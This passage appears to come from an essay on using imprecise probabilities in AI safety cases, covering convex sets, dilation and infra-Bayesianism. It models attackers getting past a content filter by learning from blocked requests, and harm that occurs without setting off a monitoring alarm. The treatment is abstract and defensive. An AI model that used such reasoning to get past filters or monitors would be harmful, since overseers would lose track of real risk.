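The 0.5 holds even if the attempts aren't independent, as long as the average number of attempts is five and each has a success probability of no more than 0.10, whatever happened before. An attacker who learned from blocked requests how to write a better document could push that probability above 0.10, so the figure has to come from tests against people who can learn in this way. The average of five also has to allow for attackers who hear that documents work better and decide to try.

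If the company is only 99% confident in the 10% figure and in its list of routes, it can also apply Bishop and colleagues' formula, which raises the limit for each attempt to 0.01 + 0.10 − 0.001 = 0.109 and the limit for the year to 0.545.

### Putting the parts together

Claims like this are harder to calculate when choices and chance events alternate, because a choice can depend on what has already happened. For example, the intruder may see where the guard is standing before choosing what to do.

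A large safety case also has to combine results from separate teams, and the answer shouldn't depend on which results they combine first. Varacca and Winskel, in *Distributing probability over nondeterminism*, show that it can. Their example has three steps:

1. A fair coin sets a number to 0 or 1.
2. The program resets the number to 0.
3. Somebody chooses whether the number ends as 0 or 1.

The same program can have different sets of possible distributions, depending on which steps an analyst combines first. If the analyst combines steps 1 and 2 first, the number is always 0 before the choice, so the final number is certain to be 0 or certain to be 1, depending on the choice. If the analyst combines steps 2 and 3 first, the choice comes straight after the coin flip. The person can then choose 0 after heads and 1 after tails, so an even chance of each number is also possible.

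Varacca and Winskel proved that the usual mathematical descriptions of choice (a set of options) and chance (a probability distribution) have no "distributive law", a general rule for swapping their order that would let them combine consistently. One remedy, which they credit to Regina Tix and Michael Mislove, is to use convex sets of distributions, which contain every weighted average of their members. With convex sets, both analysts in the example find that the final number can be 1 with any probability from 0 to 1.

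Making the set convex amounts to letting the person choose at random. That doesn't raise the worst case, just as choosing at random between the filter's two routes didn't.

Conditional claims cause trouble even with convex sets. Gürtler and Kaminski (2026), in *noDice*, give a program that can be read as an attack with an alarm. Half the time the attacker gets an easy opening, sets off no alarm and succeeds with probability 0.75. Otherwise the attacker has to choose between two methods:

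| Method | P(no alarm) | P(success) | P(success, given no alarm) in the whole program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| Clumsy | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.717 |

The careful method looks worse for the defender when the analyst studies that choice alone. For the whole program, the clumsy method gives the higher probability of harm given no alarm, because it nearly always sets off the alarm and those cases are then excluded. No real attacker would choose the clumsy method to raise that probability. A developer that claims a limit on harm "given that monitoring found nothing" therefore has to calculate the worst case for the whole system at once, and shouldn't treat the result as a prediction of what attackers will do.

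Gürtler and Kaminski's software does this kind of calculation. In one example, a vehicle crosses a runway at unpredictable speeds while an imperfect sensor reports its position. After three readings that suggest the vehicle has crossed, the probability that it is still on the runway is at most 3.6%, whatever its speeds were.

The guaranteed safe AI programme, which David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024, would apply the same idea to advanced AI. It needs a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against both. The world model can include known probabilities and leave others open, so that a guarantee holds for every distribution the model allows. Such a model would be difficult to write for a factory and much harder for a system that talks to millions of people. The guarantee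 would also not cover anything the model leaves out.

### Where does the set come from?

The 30% limit behind the filter's 0.044 is open to objection because somebody had to choose it. Suppose the logs contain 200 attempts, 10 of which used documents. A standard statistical calculation gives 95% confidence that the underlying share is below about 8%, but only if future attackers behave like past ones. Raising the limit from 8% to 30% is a judgement about how much their behaviour might change.

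Brown and Cox get their set from a list of what the attacker might be able to learn. This is easier to check than a range stated on its own, because a critic can name something missing from the list. An analyst can also start from the claim and work out which sets would support it. If the company can accept a success probability of 0.05, route B's share can be at most (0.05 − 0.02) / 0.08 = 37.5%. Critics then need to argue only about whether the share could be higher.

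A set can also allow a small probability for unlisted attacks. Suppose the analyst allows up to 1% of attempts to use unknown routes and assumes that all of those attempts succeed. The limit rises from 0.044 to 0.01 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.69 × 0.02 = 0.0538. Adding an unknown route to a plain worst case would have raised the limit to 1. The 1% is also a judgement, and it is probably harder to defend than the 30%.

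A wide set may reflect either a lack of evidence or a wish to be careful. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem doesn't separate the two, because it derives the set from a person's choices. Nehring (2016) warns that in approaches based on preferences, people's aversion to ambiguity tends to hide the ambiguity itself. If the evidence pointed to 20% and a company chose 30% to leave a safety margin, it should report both numbers. Otherwise a regulator may add a second margin without knowing about the first.

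### Learning that widens the set

New information can widen a set of probabilities, although it normally reduces uncertainty. Suppose the guard in the two-door building picks a door by tossing a fair coin, and an intruder picks one without seeing where the guard is. Nobody knows the probability q that the intruder picks door 1. A film of the evening shows only whether the two met.

Before anyone watches the film, the probability that the guard stood at door 1 is exactly 1/2. If the film shows that the guard and the intruder met, the guard was at door 1 only if the intruder was too, so the probability becomes q. If they didn't meet, it becomes 1 − q. Since q could be anything from 0 to 1, either result makes a precise probability completely uncertain, which statisticians call dilation.

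Dilation can lead people to abandon a plan they had good reason to make. Suppose the company will owe a client $1 million if the guard stood at door 1, and an insurer offers to take over the debt for $600,000 after the company watches the film. Beforehand, the company plans to refuse, because its expected loss is only $500,000. After the film, its worst expected loss is $1 million whatever the film showed, so it accepts under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. The company therefore always pays $600,000, though it knew in advance that refusing was better, and it would even pay not to see the film.

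Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, also uses convex sets of distributions and worst expected values. It avoids this problem by tracking what would have happened under a different observation. Refusing the insurance after either result costs $500,000 on average whatever q is, because a high q makes door 1 more likely after a meeting and less likely otherwise. Accepting only after a meeting could cost $800,000 on average, with an average of $300,000 spent on insurance, which the company buys half the time, and up to $500,000 lost on evenings without a meeting. If the company still counts both possible results after watching the film, it sticks to its plan.

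Interval models avoid such reversals differently, by letting the least favourable probability vary separately at each step. The plan that is best at the start then remains best at every later step, but the company must accept a more cautious limit, such as 0.64 instead of 0.25 for the thief.

A developer that updates its safety case every month could face the same problem with its monitoring data. If its worst-case figure would rise after either a quiet month or a busy one, the developer might withdraw a system it had good reason to keep. It can avoid this by deciding before the data arrive which results would lead it to restrict the system, and by checking the whole plan against every distribution in the set.
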